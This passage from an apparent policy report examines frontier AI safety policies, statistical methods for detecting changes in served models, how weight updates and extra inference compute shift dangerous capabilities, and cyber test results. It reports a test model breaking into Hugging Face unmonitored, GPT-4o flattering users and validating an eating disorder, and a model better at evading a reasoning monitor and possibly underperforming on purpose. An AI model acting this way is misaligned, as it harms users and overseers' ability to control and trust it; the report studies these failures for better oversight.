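A second number in the 2023 policy, a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold, failed for a more fundamental reason. In principle, such a buffer makes a testing interval safe. If a model is at least a sixfold rise in effective compute below the threshold, and the developer tests again after a fourfold rise, the model will still be below the threshold by a factor of at least 6 ÷ 4 = 1.5. But this works only if the developer can measure the distance to the threshold. Anthropic found that its techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence, and that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish the buffer. Without that measurement, a developer cannot show that a fourfold interval is safe.

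Tests chosen in advance also go out of date. Anthropic argues in its policy's changelog that such tests may miss emerging risks or be stricter than the real threshold requires, and that its most accurate tests change too often for its board to approve each one beforehand. OpenAI (2026) also updated some of its alignment evaluations less than three weeks after releasing GPT-6 Astra, and added the model's results on the new versions to the system card.

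Numerical thresholds can be hard to define. One of Anthropic's thresholds, for AI that automates AI research, includes a doubling in the pace of AI progress. Readers of the February 2026 version pointed out that this could mean either twice the progress or twice the productivity of researchers. Anthropic clarified the wording in April and revised the threshold again in July, acknowledging that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

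Under OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not prove that it has. The company therefore also considers expert testing, outside evaluations and the quality of the tests before it reaches "a holistic judgment".

These are good reasons not to rely on numbers alone, but much weaker reasons for having no numerical minimum, because the 2025 policy already combined numerical triggers with judgment. It let the Responsible Scaling Officer order an assessment below those triggers. Anthropic still uses numbers to schedule its Risk Reports, but it dropped the number that measured capability.

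Outsiders can also check more easily whether a company has kept a promise if the promise includes a number. Because its policy specified three months, Anthropic could report that it was three days late. About once a year, it now commissions an outside review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures, but the policy excludes "substantive outcomes" from this review. A reviewer can easily establish whether a Risk Report appeared within six months. In most cases, though, the policy does not require anyone outside the company to examine substantive questions, such as whether Anthropic was right to decide that a new model was not "significantly more capable". It requires external review of a Risk Report only if Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, requests it, or if the report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automating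 AI research.

The biggest risk of relying on judgement is that the developer may underestimate its own model. During testing in 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model. The company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that OpenAI had underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). A rule that calls for closer scrutiny only when the developer already believes a model is dangerous will fail in this situation, whereas a scheduled test does not depend on that belief.

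### OpenAI's changes since August 2026

On August 18, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would change its Preparedness Framework. Press reports called this a rewrite, while OpenAI promised in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) to "evolve" the framework to cover safeguards across both training and deployment. The company cited the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cyberattacks.

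On August 7, OpenAI determined that Astra might have critical capabilities. Without waiting for proof, it began to require monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools. It also imposed its strictest security rules on work with Astra and paused many training and evaluation jobs until they met those rules. The monitoring takes roughly 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models. Suspicion alone can trigger safeguards if a company has decided in advance to act on it.

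Some of the new rules are firmer than those for released models. OpenAI now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on any model at least as capable as its Sol model. This requirement uses a named model as a fixed reference, as Anthropic's promise about Opus 4.5 does. When the monitoring flags a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

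Developers could apply the same principle to updates. At present, they run a full assessment only if they conclude that a change is material. They could instead give themselves a fixed period, perhaps two weeks, to show that a change is immaterial, and begin a full assessment if they cannot. They would still judge each change themselves, but they would test more when in doubt.

OpenAI has since extended its rules for models in development. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to put this into practice. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* divided a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, each with its own safeguards. OpenAI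 contains models in isolated environments during research, tests their alignment and monitors them closely during internal use, and protects against misuse and misalignment once they are public. A released model that gains a new tool or a longer reasoning budget stays in external deployment, so the stages do not by themselves require a new assessment.

The company has also shown renewed interest in numerical measures. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) describes its proposal for common limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. Developers would have to show adequate safeguards at each new threshold. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other tests to judge when a model has reached a threshold, but it has not said where the thresholds should be. Perplexity could help companies compare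 newly trained models, but it would miss many changes after release, because connecting a model to a terminal or letting it reason for longer does not change how well its weights predict text.

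## How to tell that a served model has changed

The triggers in these laws and policies work only if somebody notices the change. Developers should be best placed to notice, because they make most of the changes. But different teams may control the weights, the prompts, the classifiers and the servers, and a change that one team considers routine can undermine a test result that another team relies on.

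### A change log inside the developer

A developer needs a single internal log covering the model, system and surface layers. Abraham and Bucknall think developers should disclose any change to the system layer, including to tokenizers (which split text into the pieces a model reads). The log should cover that layer as well as the weights, their numerical precision, the serving software and any differences between the apps and the API. Each component should have a named owner. Each entry should give the date, the old and new versions, the models and customers affected, and whether the owner decided that the change needs no test, a light-touch evaluation or a full assessment.

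The release software should reject any change that lacks such a decision. Otherwise staff will mostly log the changes they already consider important, which are the least likely to be overlooked.

Deciding correctly whether a served model has changed is harder than keeping the log, as Anthropic found in spring 2026 with Claude Code, its programming agent. Users had complained for weeks that the agent was getting worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes in the company's products, which did not affect the API.

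| Dates in 2026 | What Anthropic changed | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium to reduce delays | Users found the agent less intelligent |
| March 26 to April 10 | Cleared old reasoning when a user returned to a session after an hour | A bug cleared it again at every later turn, so the agent became forgetful and repetitive |
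| April 16 to April 20 | Added a system prompt line limiting the length of answers | Scores on one evaluation fell by 3% |

Anthropic made all three changes deliberately, so a log would have included them. But Anthropic misjudged their effect. It intended the second change only to make resumed sessions cheaper and faster. An owner should therefore classify a change by what the component can affect, not by its purpose. Anything that alters what an agent remembers should get at least a light-touch evaluation.

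Anthropic also missed the problems in its tests at first. It had tested the new prompt line for several weeks without finding a regression, and discovered the 3% drop only when it removed lines from the prompt one at a time and ran a broader set of evaluations. The software news site InfoQ (2026) reports that staff were also using different builds from the public. Stella Laurenzo, an outsider, analysed 6,852 session files and found that the agent had shifted from researching problems first to editing code straight away. Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, and to introduce changes gradually if they might make the model less capable.

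Customers helped find these faults because the product got worse. They are unlikely to complain if a new prompt makes a model 3% better at attacking software, so a developer cannot rely on complaints to reveal a change that increases risk.

### Changes that nobody decided to make

Even a complete log will miss faults that the developer does not know about. In August and early September 2025, three infrastructure bugs degraded the answers of several Claude models. According to Anthropic's status notes from the time, reproduced in *Anthropic status* (Willison, 2025), one bug affected Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4 and became more widespread from August 29. Another affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Haiku 3.5 from August 26 to September 5. Anthropic had also reported bugs that affected Opus 4 and 4.1 for 56.5 hours.

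Anthropic's notes described the first bug as affecting "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that the share reached 16% at its peak, and cites routing errors that sent requests to misconfigured servers. The faults at first looked like normal variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Some users suspected that Anthropic was saving money by serving a weaker model. In *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025), Anthropic blamed the bugs alone and denied ever reducing quality because of demand or server load.

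A developer has to monitor what its servers produce, as well as what its staff have changed. Outsiders can run many of the same tests, since these require only API access.

### Comparing two sets of answers

To tell whether a served model has changed, a tester needs to compare many answers statistically. The same model can answer the same prompt differently, because models choose their words partly at random. Even without that randomness, hardware and software affect the output. In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) turned the randomness off for two open models and compared the outputs of their own copies with those of commercial providers. Across 100 prompts, the outputs never matched exactly.

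Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed one that works as follows:

1. The tester chooses 25 prompts. Theirs asked the model to continue short extracts from Wikipedia in five languages.
2. The tester collects an average of ten answers per prompt from a reference version of the model, and as many from the API. Each answer is at most 50 tokens long.
3. For each pair of answers to the same prompt, a program counts the positions at which both have the same token.
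4. The program averages these counts within each group and between the groups, and calculates a score:

   score = average within reference + average within API − 2 × average between groups

5. The program shuffles the answers between the groups many times and recalculates the score. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles produce a score as high as the original, the tester concludes that the models differ.

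Suppose two answers from the same version match at 12 positions on average. If the API still serves that version, answers from different groups will also match at about 12 positions, and the score will be about 12 + 12 − 24 = 0. If the API's model has changed, answers from different groups might match at only 9 positions, which gives 12 + 12 − 18 = 6.

The tester chooses the false-alarm rate, here 5%. That is acceptable for a single audit, but daily tests of a model that never changed would produce about 365 × 0.05 ≈ 18 false alarms a year. Anyone who monitors a model continuously should set a lower rate or repeat the test before acting on an alarm.

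In simulations, the test had a median detection rate of 77.4% for models that were quantized or had a watermark (a hidden statistical pattern in the text). It was much weaker when the only change was a reduction in precision from 32 to 16 bits. Gao and colleagues then tested 31 commercial endpoints (the addresses through which customers reach a model) for Meta's Llama models and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. With the false-alarm rate set at 1%, they would expect less than one false alarm among the 31. Each audit cost under a dollar.

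Cai and colleagues had less success with the same test. It detected 8-bit quantization of smaller models less than 20% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. They also trained classifiers on 10,000 text samples per model version to recognise quantized models, but these did no better than guessing. A negative result from a test of text alone is therefore weak evidence that nothing has changed. Differences in serving software could also make two copies of the same model look different.

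For Llama, the tester can run Meta's published weights as the reference. The weights of Claude and GPT are secret, so an outsider has to use the API's earlier answers. Someone must collect these before the change, ideally on the day of release. A tester who starts collecting answers in March cannot tell whether the model is still the one the developer assessed in January.

### Cheaper tests for continuous monitoring

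Before a model produces a token, it assigns a probability to every possible token. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, which contain far more information than the chosen token. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect model changes by comparing these values over time. The method sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply and records the values. Because they fluctuate slightly, it averages ten readings from each period, then shuffles the readings between periods to test whether the averages differ by more than chance. It can detect a change as small as a single step of fine-tuning.

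They monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, none of them on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the providers they contacted refused to give details and two did not reply, so nobody knows how many of the 37 were false alarms. The main drawback is that the method needs log probabilities, which only 23% of the endpoints they could reach through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned. Anthropic's API did not offer them when Cai and colleagues checked in March 2025.

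The 2026 method, B3IT, needs only the text of the answer. It uses "border inputs", prompts whose two most likely first tokens are almost tied. With randomness turned off, most prompts produce the same first token every time, and a small change to the weights rarely alters it. A border input sometimes produces one token and sometimes the other, until a small change breaks the tie and only one still appears. To find border inputs, the tester sends many very short prompts three times each and keeps those that produce more than one answer. The tester then samples five of them 50 times each as a reference, and three times each at every later check.

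If two tokens are equally likely, all three samples will be the same with probability 2 × (1/2)³ = 1/4, even if the model has not changed. Chauvin and colleagues therefore averaged the results over the five prompts. When they monitored 53 live endpoints for 23 days, they also counted a change only if it lasted at least four days. They found eight changes, one of which matched an entry in the provider's public changelog.

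The table compares the three methods. AUC is the probability that a test gives a higher score to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The AUC figures come from small open models with slight modifications, and the two papers used different sets of models.

| Method | Requests for one comparison | Cost of hourly monitoring for a year | Detection | False alarms |
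|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model Equality Testing | 25 prompts, about 10 answers to each from both versions | $146 | Median 77.4% in its own simulations; AUC 0.67 on slight modifications | Tester chooses the rate, such as 5% |
| Log-probability tracking | 1 prompt, 10 answers from both versions | $0.14 | AUC 0.92 | Tester chooses the rate in the laboratory; unknown on live endpoints |
| B3IT | 5 prompts, 50 reference answers and 3 new answers to each | $2.20 | AUC 0.90 | Unknown on live endpoints |

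The costs are based on OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1. They cover one new answer per prompt each hour for the first two methods and three for B3IT.

At these prices a company could monitor every model it uses, but it would still miss some faults. The four-day rule would have excluded the bugs that affected Opus for 56.5 hours. A fault that affects one request in a hundred would affect none of the 15 requests in a B3IT check about 86% of the time. B3IT also needs access to the first token the model generates, and it failed on two endpoints that hid the model's reasoning. This seriously limits its use on frontier models, which often reason before they answer. Providers that want to conceal a change can defeat many of these tests.

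### Different answers and dangerous abilities

People can easily mistake a change in a model's behaviour for a change in its ability, as the response to an early study of GPT-4 shows. *How is ChatGPT's behavior changing over time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March and June 2023 versions of the model. On questions about whether a number was prime, telling the model to reason step by step improved the March version's accuracy by 24.4% but made almost no difference to the June version's. The June version also produced far less code that ran without edits. Many people took these results as proof that GPT-4 had become worse.

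Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, found a different explanation. All 500 numbers in the test were prime. When they tried 500 composite numbers, the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "composite", so neither was really checking whether the numbers were prime. In the programming test, the June version had added text around its code, and the study counted this as a failure without checking whether the code was correct. Zou, who co-wrote the study, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse.

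Despite this objection, the changes can still cause problems, because software that expects bare code will fail if the model adds a sentence of explanation. But the objection matters for dangerous-capability tests. If an updated model scores lower on a cyber test, the developer should check whether only the format of its answers has changed before concluding that the model is safer.

Statistical tests can detect that a model's outputs have changed, but they are a weak guide to whether its abilities have. When Gao and colleagues compared endpoints on programming problems, the distance between their outputs explained only about 39% of the variation in how far their accuracy differed. Wording can change a lot while ability stays the same. Log-probability tracking cannot distinguish a new model from new server software. An alarm is a reason to ask the provider what changed and to run a light-touch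 evaluation of dangerous abilities, but it is not evidence that risk has increased.

Risk can also change without triggering an alarm. For the hypothetical coding model, a monitor that sends the letter "x" would not detect that the developer had opened the service to the public, and it would probably miss the new code-running tool. It would also miss the removal of a classifier that reacts only to questions about pathogens. These tests are best at detecting changes to the weights and the serving software, so they cannot replace the developer's log.

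Outsiders may also lack permission to test. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of nine providers have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere explicitly prohibits benchmarking, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to compete with them. In July 2025 Anthropic withdrew OpenAI's access to Claude under such a rule, and benchmarking was among Anthropic's concerns, according to press reports. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing in the public interest. The EU's AI Office could use its existing powers to demand the log probabilities that many APIs withhold.

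## Judging an update to the weights

When a developer changes a model's weights, it has to decide which earlier test results still apply. The developer knows what it did to the weights, but customers and regulators often know little beyond the version number, which is a poor guide to how much the model's dangerous abilities have changed.

### Version numbers

The table compares pairs of OpenAI models on tests of hacking ability. The capture-the-flag scores come from OpenAI's *Strengthening cyber resilience as AI capabilities advance* (2025), and the CyberGym scores come from the security news site CyberMaterial. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the testing company Irregular, gives the results for FrontierCyber, Irregular's own set of challenges on real systems. Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check* and Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved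 Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) each report one of the ExploitGym scores. The last row covers Zero Energy, a simulated company network built by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), and comes from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).

| Older model | Newer model | Test | Older score | Newer score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | Capture-the-flag (hacking puzzles) | 27% | 76% |
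| GPT-5.5-Cyber, preview | GPT-5.5-Cyber, updated | CyberGym (reproducing known flaws) | 81.8% | 85.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra | FrontierCyber | 34 of 226 | 86 of 226 |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6 Cyber | ExploitGym (exploiting a given flaw) | 42.4% | 48.5% |
| GPT-6 Astra | GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 11 runs of 11 (a fault stopped the 12th) | 12 runs of 12 |

The largest gain, 49 percentage points in three months, came between versions 5 and 5.1. The gain from 5.6 to 6 was 23 points, and the updated GPT-5.5-Cyber improved without a new version number. These gains come from different tests, so they are not strictly comparable, but their size clearly does not follow the version numbering.

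Two models with the same version number can also differ in capability. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and the cheaper GPT-6.2 Sol together in November 2026. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that only Astra reached the company's High threshold for AI self-improvement.

### Kinds of weight change

**Further post-training** usually means that the developer trains the model on examples of good answers, then has it write its own, scores them with several reward signals and makes high-scoring answers more likely. This tends to improve the skills the developer trained and related ones, so a model that gets better at programming will often get better at hacking. It can also make refusals stronger or weaker, even if nobody meant to change them. Even if the new training data contained nothing about weapons or hacking, the developer should keep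 an old result only after running the dangerous-capability and jailbreak tests on both the baseline version and the update and finding no meaningful difference.

**A refreshed checkpoint** is a new version of the weights served under the old name. Developers usually make it by further post-training, so it needs the same evidence. The unchanged name is not evidence that the old results still apply, though it makes people likely to assume they do. In the CyberGym example, the share of tasks the model failed fell from 18.2% to 14.4%, a drop of about a fifth. OpenAI published a separate safety report, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), when it refreshed those two models in October. The report covers topics including jailbreaks, hallucinations and alignment.

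**Distillation** usually produces a student weaker than its teacher, but the student may still be dangerous. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) treats the flagship Sol, the lower-cost Terra and the still cheaper Luna as High in both cybersecurity and biological and chemical risk. OpenAI may not have used distillation to make the smaller two, but they show that a cheaper model can still warrant a High rating.

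When a developer distils a student model from a fully assessed teacher, the teacher's capability result can serve as an upper limit if the student scores no higher on the relevant tests. The EU code's rule on "similarly safe or safer" models works the same way. If the teacher is a stronger model that the developer never released, the student has to be compared with that model, not with the last public one. Safeguard results do not carry over, because the student learns to refuse only if its training examples include enough refusals.

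**Quantization**, which rounds the weights, usually leaves the model's abilities unchanged or slightly reduced, so the original capability result is normally a reasonable upper limit. The exception is an ability that the developer tried to remove with small adjustments to the weights, since rounding could undo some of them. Rounding could weaken refusals in the same way. The developer should therefore repeat the jailbreak tests and a sample of the dangerous-capability tests, even if the quantized model matches the original on general benchmarks. These tests should use the precision that customers will get, since a good result for an 8-bit copy would not be enough to clear a 4-bit one.

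**Specialised variants** are the clearest case for new tests. On November 5, 2026, OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of GPT-6 Astra with further training for security work. Security researchers often have to write a working attack to prove that a flaw is serious, and general-purpose models refuse many requests for help with this. Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reports that OpenAI trains its cyber models to refuse fewer of these requests and to be better at the work. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, the company also trained the model to stay within the limits that researchers set. Because the training is meant to improve the model's skills as well as reduce its refusals, it would be wrong to reuse Astra's capability scores for the variant.

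OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 flaws in Linux and produced working exploits for 948 of them, while GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research software. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the specialised training, because GPT-6 Cyber also started from a better base model. The ExploitGym scores in the table are more useful because they compare GPT-6 Cyber with Astra, its base model, though OpenAI may have run the two tests under different conditions. Part of the six-point gain could also come from GPT-6 Cyber refusing fewer tasks, since a refusal counts as a failure. OpenAI could separate willingness from skill by testing a helpful-only version of Astra alongside GPT-6 Cyber.

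OpenAI rated GPT-6 Cyber as Critical, the highest level, but Astra already had that rating, so it could not reflect any further gain. The safeguards changed more. GPT-6 Cyber refuses fewer requests, so OpenAI initially limited it to a small group of approved customers. Astra's jailbreak results are not useful for judging this arrangement, and a new assessment has to examine how well the company checks its customers and monitors what they do. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6-Cyber in August, The Next Web pointed out that the company's framework governs what a model can do, but not who gets access to it.

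A variant can also affect risks outside its speciality. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), on a model for the life sciences, reports many biology tests but also has sections on cybersecurity and AI self-improvement.

### Choosing a yardstick

Training compute is the easiest measure of an update, because the developer knows it before testing starts, but it is also the least reliable. OpenAI acknowledges in its Preparedness Framework that advances in reasoning can unlock new capabilities with less training than before. A developer can also change a model's behaviour without extra compute by giving one reward signal more influence than another. A large amount of added compute is therefore a good reason to retest, but an update that used little compute may still need retesting.

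General benchmarks measure the finished model, and developers run them anyway. The difficulty is that different abilities do not move in step. Amin (2026), in *The Growing Pains of Frontier Models*, compared coding scores with graduate-level science scores for 34 models, mostly as reported by their developers. The two were strongly correlated (r = 0.72), and the best-fitting line was:

science score = 0.513 × coding score + 46.4

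For a model that scores 80% on coding, this predicts a science score of about 87%, with a 95% prediction interval of 71% to 100%. If a coding score predicts a science score this loosely, it is unlikely to be an adequate substitute for a test on pathogens. Benchmarks also stop distinguishing between models as scores approach the maximum. The five best coding models in Amin's sample were within 1.3 points of each other on coding, while their science scores were spread over 9.1 points.

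Dangerous-capability tests measure what the developer needs to know, but models can reach the maximum score on these too. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes Zero Energy, a demanding test on a network that had been through a security design review and had no deliberately planted way in. Both Astra models succeeded in every run they completed, so the test cannot show whether the newer one is better. A model with a true success rate of 78% would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding 12 times out of 12, since 0.78¹² ≈ 0.05. Testers could compare speed instead. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) gives a time for the newer model.

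Small differences in score can also be due to chance. On a test with 226 tasks and scores near 40%, two equally capable models could differ by up to about nine points. To detect a smaller gain, a developer needs more tasks or several attempts at each one.

The developer should also rerun the baseline version instead of copying its score from the old system card. OpenAI warns in the GPT-6 Astra card that scores from earlier cards are generally not directly comparable, because graders, datasets and policies change. Less than three weeks after publishing that card, OpenAI corrected Astra's results on a health test because of a misconfiguration. A developer can rerun the baseline only if it has kept the old weights and a record of how it tested them.

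Developers should not use a change in refusals to judge capability. GPT-5.6-Cyber had looser restrictions than OpenAI's general-purpose models, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026). But The Next Web reported that OpenAI rated it High in cybersecurity, the same rating as GPT-5.6 Sol. Refusals and capability can also rise together. In a set of jailbreak tests that included cyberattacks, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra refused more often than Sol, although Astra was much better at hacking.

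Refusals can also distort capability scores. OpenAI counts a refusal as a success on its biology tests to get a cautious upper limit on what the model can do. As a result, an update that only makes the model refuse more often will appear to make it more capable.

Comparisons of refusals tend to favour the newer model. OpenAI built its fixed set of jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models, so it expected those models to do worse. It partly corrected for this by taking half the prompts from an attacker model that it had not used in training. Evaluators should test an updated model on new attacks as well as the old ones.

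A sound judgement of an update to the weights needs at least a dangerous-capability test on a version of the model that does not refuse and a jailbreak test on the version customers will get. Compute and general benchmarks can justify more testing, but they can't replace either test.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, shows that an update can pass most of its tests and still make a model behave badly. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update made the model sycophantic: it flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In a case described in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked ChatGPT for affirmations about hunger pangs and dizziness, and it supplied them.

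OpenAI had combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Users sometimes prefer an answer that agrees with them, so training on their ratings probably made the problem worse.

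Before launch, the update went through these checks:

- **Offline tests** covered mathematics, coding, chat performance and personality. The results generally looked good.
- **Safety tests** mainly covered harm by malicious users, along with answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the tests required for launch measured sycophancy.
- **A user trial** gave the new version to a small number of people, who seemed to like it.
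- **Expert testers** spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

The metrics were good but the testers were uneasy, and OpenAI chose to launch the update. The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday the company could see a problem, and that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

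OpenAI had expected this update to be fairly subtle, but concluded that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch" and changed its launch rules. Problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality can now block a launch, even if the only evidence is a proxy measure or a tester's impression and the user trial went well. OpenAI also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, and planned an optional early trial for some updates. It promised to announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

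The user trial was a particularly weak safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward signal. If a developer trains a model to please users, a trial that asks users whether they are pleased is almost certain to go well. The same would apply to a dangerous-capability test that resembled the training data too closely. Testing each change separately was also inadequate, since the fault appeared only when OpenAI combined the changes. Developers should therefore test the final weights, however thoroughly they have tested each change.

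### Do small updates matter?

The GPT-4o episode concerned behaviour, so it is only indirect evidence about dangerous abilities. The release of GPT-6.2 Astra, 11 weeks after GPT-6 Astra, is direct evidence about those abilities, and it supports both sides of the argument.

Little changed on many measures. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, a commentary on the system card, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that the new model did slightly worse on OpenAI's tests for High biological capability and improved only slightly on those for Critical. It performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. Its cyber rating stayed at Critical, and both models mastered Zero Energy.

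But GPT-6.2 Astra was also the first model OpenAI had released to the public that met its High threshold for AI self-improvement. A model meets this threshold if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a highly capable mid-career engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. OpenAI's tests also found that the new model resisted jailbreaks less well, so the company adjusted which requests the model refuses. In some tests the model was better at evading a monitor that reads its reasoning. OpenAI found all this because it had repeated a wide range of tests, as its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) shows. A developer that had rerun only the cyber and biology tests might have concluded that almost nothing had changed.

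The new rating does not show how large the improvement was, because a model just below a threshold needs only a small gain to cross it. The flat biology scores are also inconclusive, because GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being tested than its predecessor did, and Mowshowitz worries that it may have deliberately underperformed.

Most small updates probably leave most risk ratings unchanged, but developers can't tell in advance which ones will change a rating. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presented the new models mainly as better and more efficient at professional work, so a customer would have had little reason to expect a new risk rating.

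When releases are frequent, even a rare exception becomes likely over time. Between October 7 and November 17, 2026, OpenAI issued the refreshed GPT-6 Sol and Luna, GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-Rosalind-6, GPT-6 Cyber and the GPT-6.2 models. If each release independently had a 1 in 20 chance of changing a result that matters, the chance of at least one exception among these five releases would be 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Over a year at the same pace, with about 44 releases, it would be about 90%.

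## Giving the same model more computing time

A model can become more capable without any change to its weights if it gets more inference compute. AISI tested GPT-5.5 on a set of hacking tasks with a limit of 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Six of the tasks would take a human expert eight hours or more. GPT-5.5 solved five of those six on every attempt but was less reliable on the last one. When the testers removed the limit, it solved that one every time too, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*

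### Ways to use more computing time

The simplest way to give a model more computing time is to let it reason for longer before it answers, so that it can check its work and try another approach. Many providers offer this as an effort setting. More effort usually helps on hard tasks, but not always. According to Anthropic's corrected system card for Fable 5, the model did best on Vending-Bench, a simulated business, at "high" effort, not "max". So a tester should try several settings and keep the best score.

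An agent working on a long task also has a token budget, which covers everything it reads and writes. A larger budget gives it more time to explore and fix its mistakes. Long runs used to end early when they filled the model's context, the amount of text it can take in at once. Software can now get around this limit through compaction, which replaces the early part of a run with a summary. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) began compaction at 130,000 tokens and let runs continue to as many as 30 million.

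A user can also run the same task many times and keep the attempt that worked. Parallel agents can make these attempts at the same time, so 100 attempts need not take longer than one. Agents can also divide up a task, but the calculation below applies only to separate attempts at the whole task.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

If a model succeeds with probability p on each attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

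1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts has about an 87% chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts. A tester who made only ten attempts would have an 82% chance of seeing no success. Ten failures in a row are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26%, at the 95% confidence level.

This is how the university in the earlier example could find abilities that the developer had missed. A model that solves a task on only 1.4% of attempts has an even chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts.

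METR (2026) describes a measure called cost-of-pass, which is the expected cost of one success. It equals the cost of one attempt divided by the chance that the attempt succeeds. At $10 per attempt and a 2% success rate, a success costs $500 on average.

The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that the user can recognise a success. The attempts are not independent if the model makes the same mistake each time, or if the first failed attack alerts the victim. The formula also applies to one task at a time, so using it on an average score can be badly misleading. On SRE-Bench, a test of analysing software without its source code, GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of tasks at the first attempt and 68.7% within four, according to OpenAI figures reported in noze's *GPT-6 Astra*. If each attempt at every task had independently had a 55.9% chance of success, Sol would have solved 96% within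 four. Evidently it could solve some tasks easily and others hardly ever, and retrying helped little with the harder ones.

In much of hacking, an attacker can easily tell whether an attempt worked, because they either get into the system or don't. Someone with 100 different protocols for growing a pathogen and no laboratory to test them in would find it much harder to tell which ones work. Research quoted by METR found that without an automatic check, common ways of choosing the best answer stop improving after several hundred samples. Repeated attempts are therefore a greater concern for cyberattacks than for biological advice, unless the user has the expertise or equipment to check the answers.

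A small test also gives a rough value for p. NIST, the US standards agency, reports that the open model Kimi K3 completed The Last Ones, an AISI simulation of an attack on a weakly defended company network, in one of ten attempts. If its true success rate is 10%, an attacker who made 22 attempts would have a 90% chance of succeeding at least once. But one success in ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.25% to 45%. At the bottom of that range, the attacker's chance would be only about 5%.

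### What larger budgets have revealed

The table shows how results changed when testers raised the token budget. The first five rows come from McFadyen and colleagues, who averaged results across six models released between May 2025 and March 2026. These rows start from the typical budget in published tests, or from the upper end of the range where budgets vary. The last two rows come from AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* and *More compute, more capability*.

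| Test | Lower budget (tokens) | Higher budget (tokens) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
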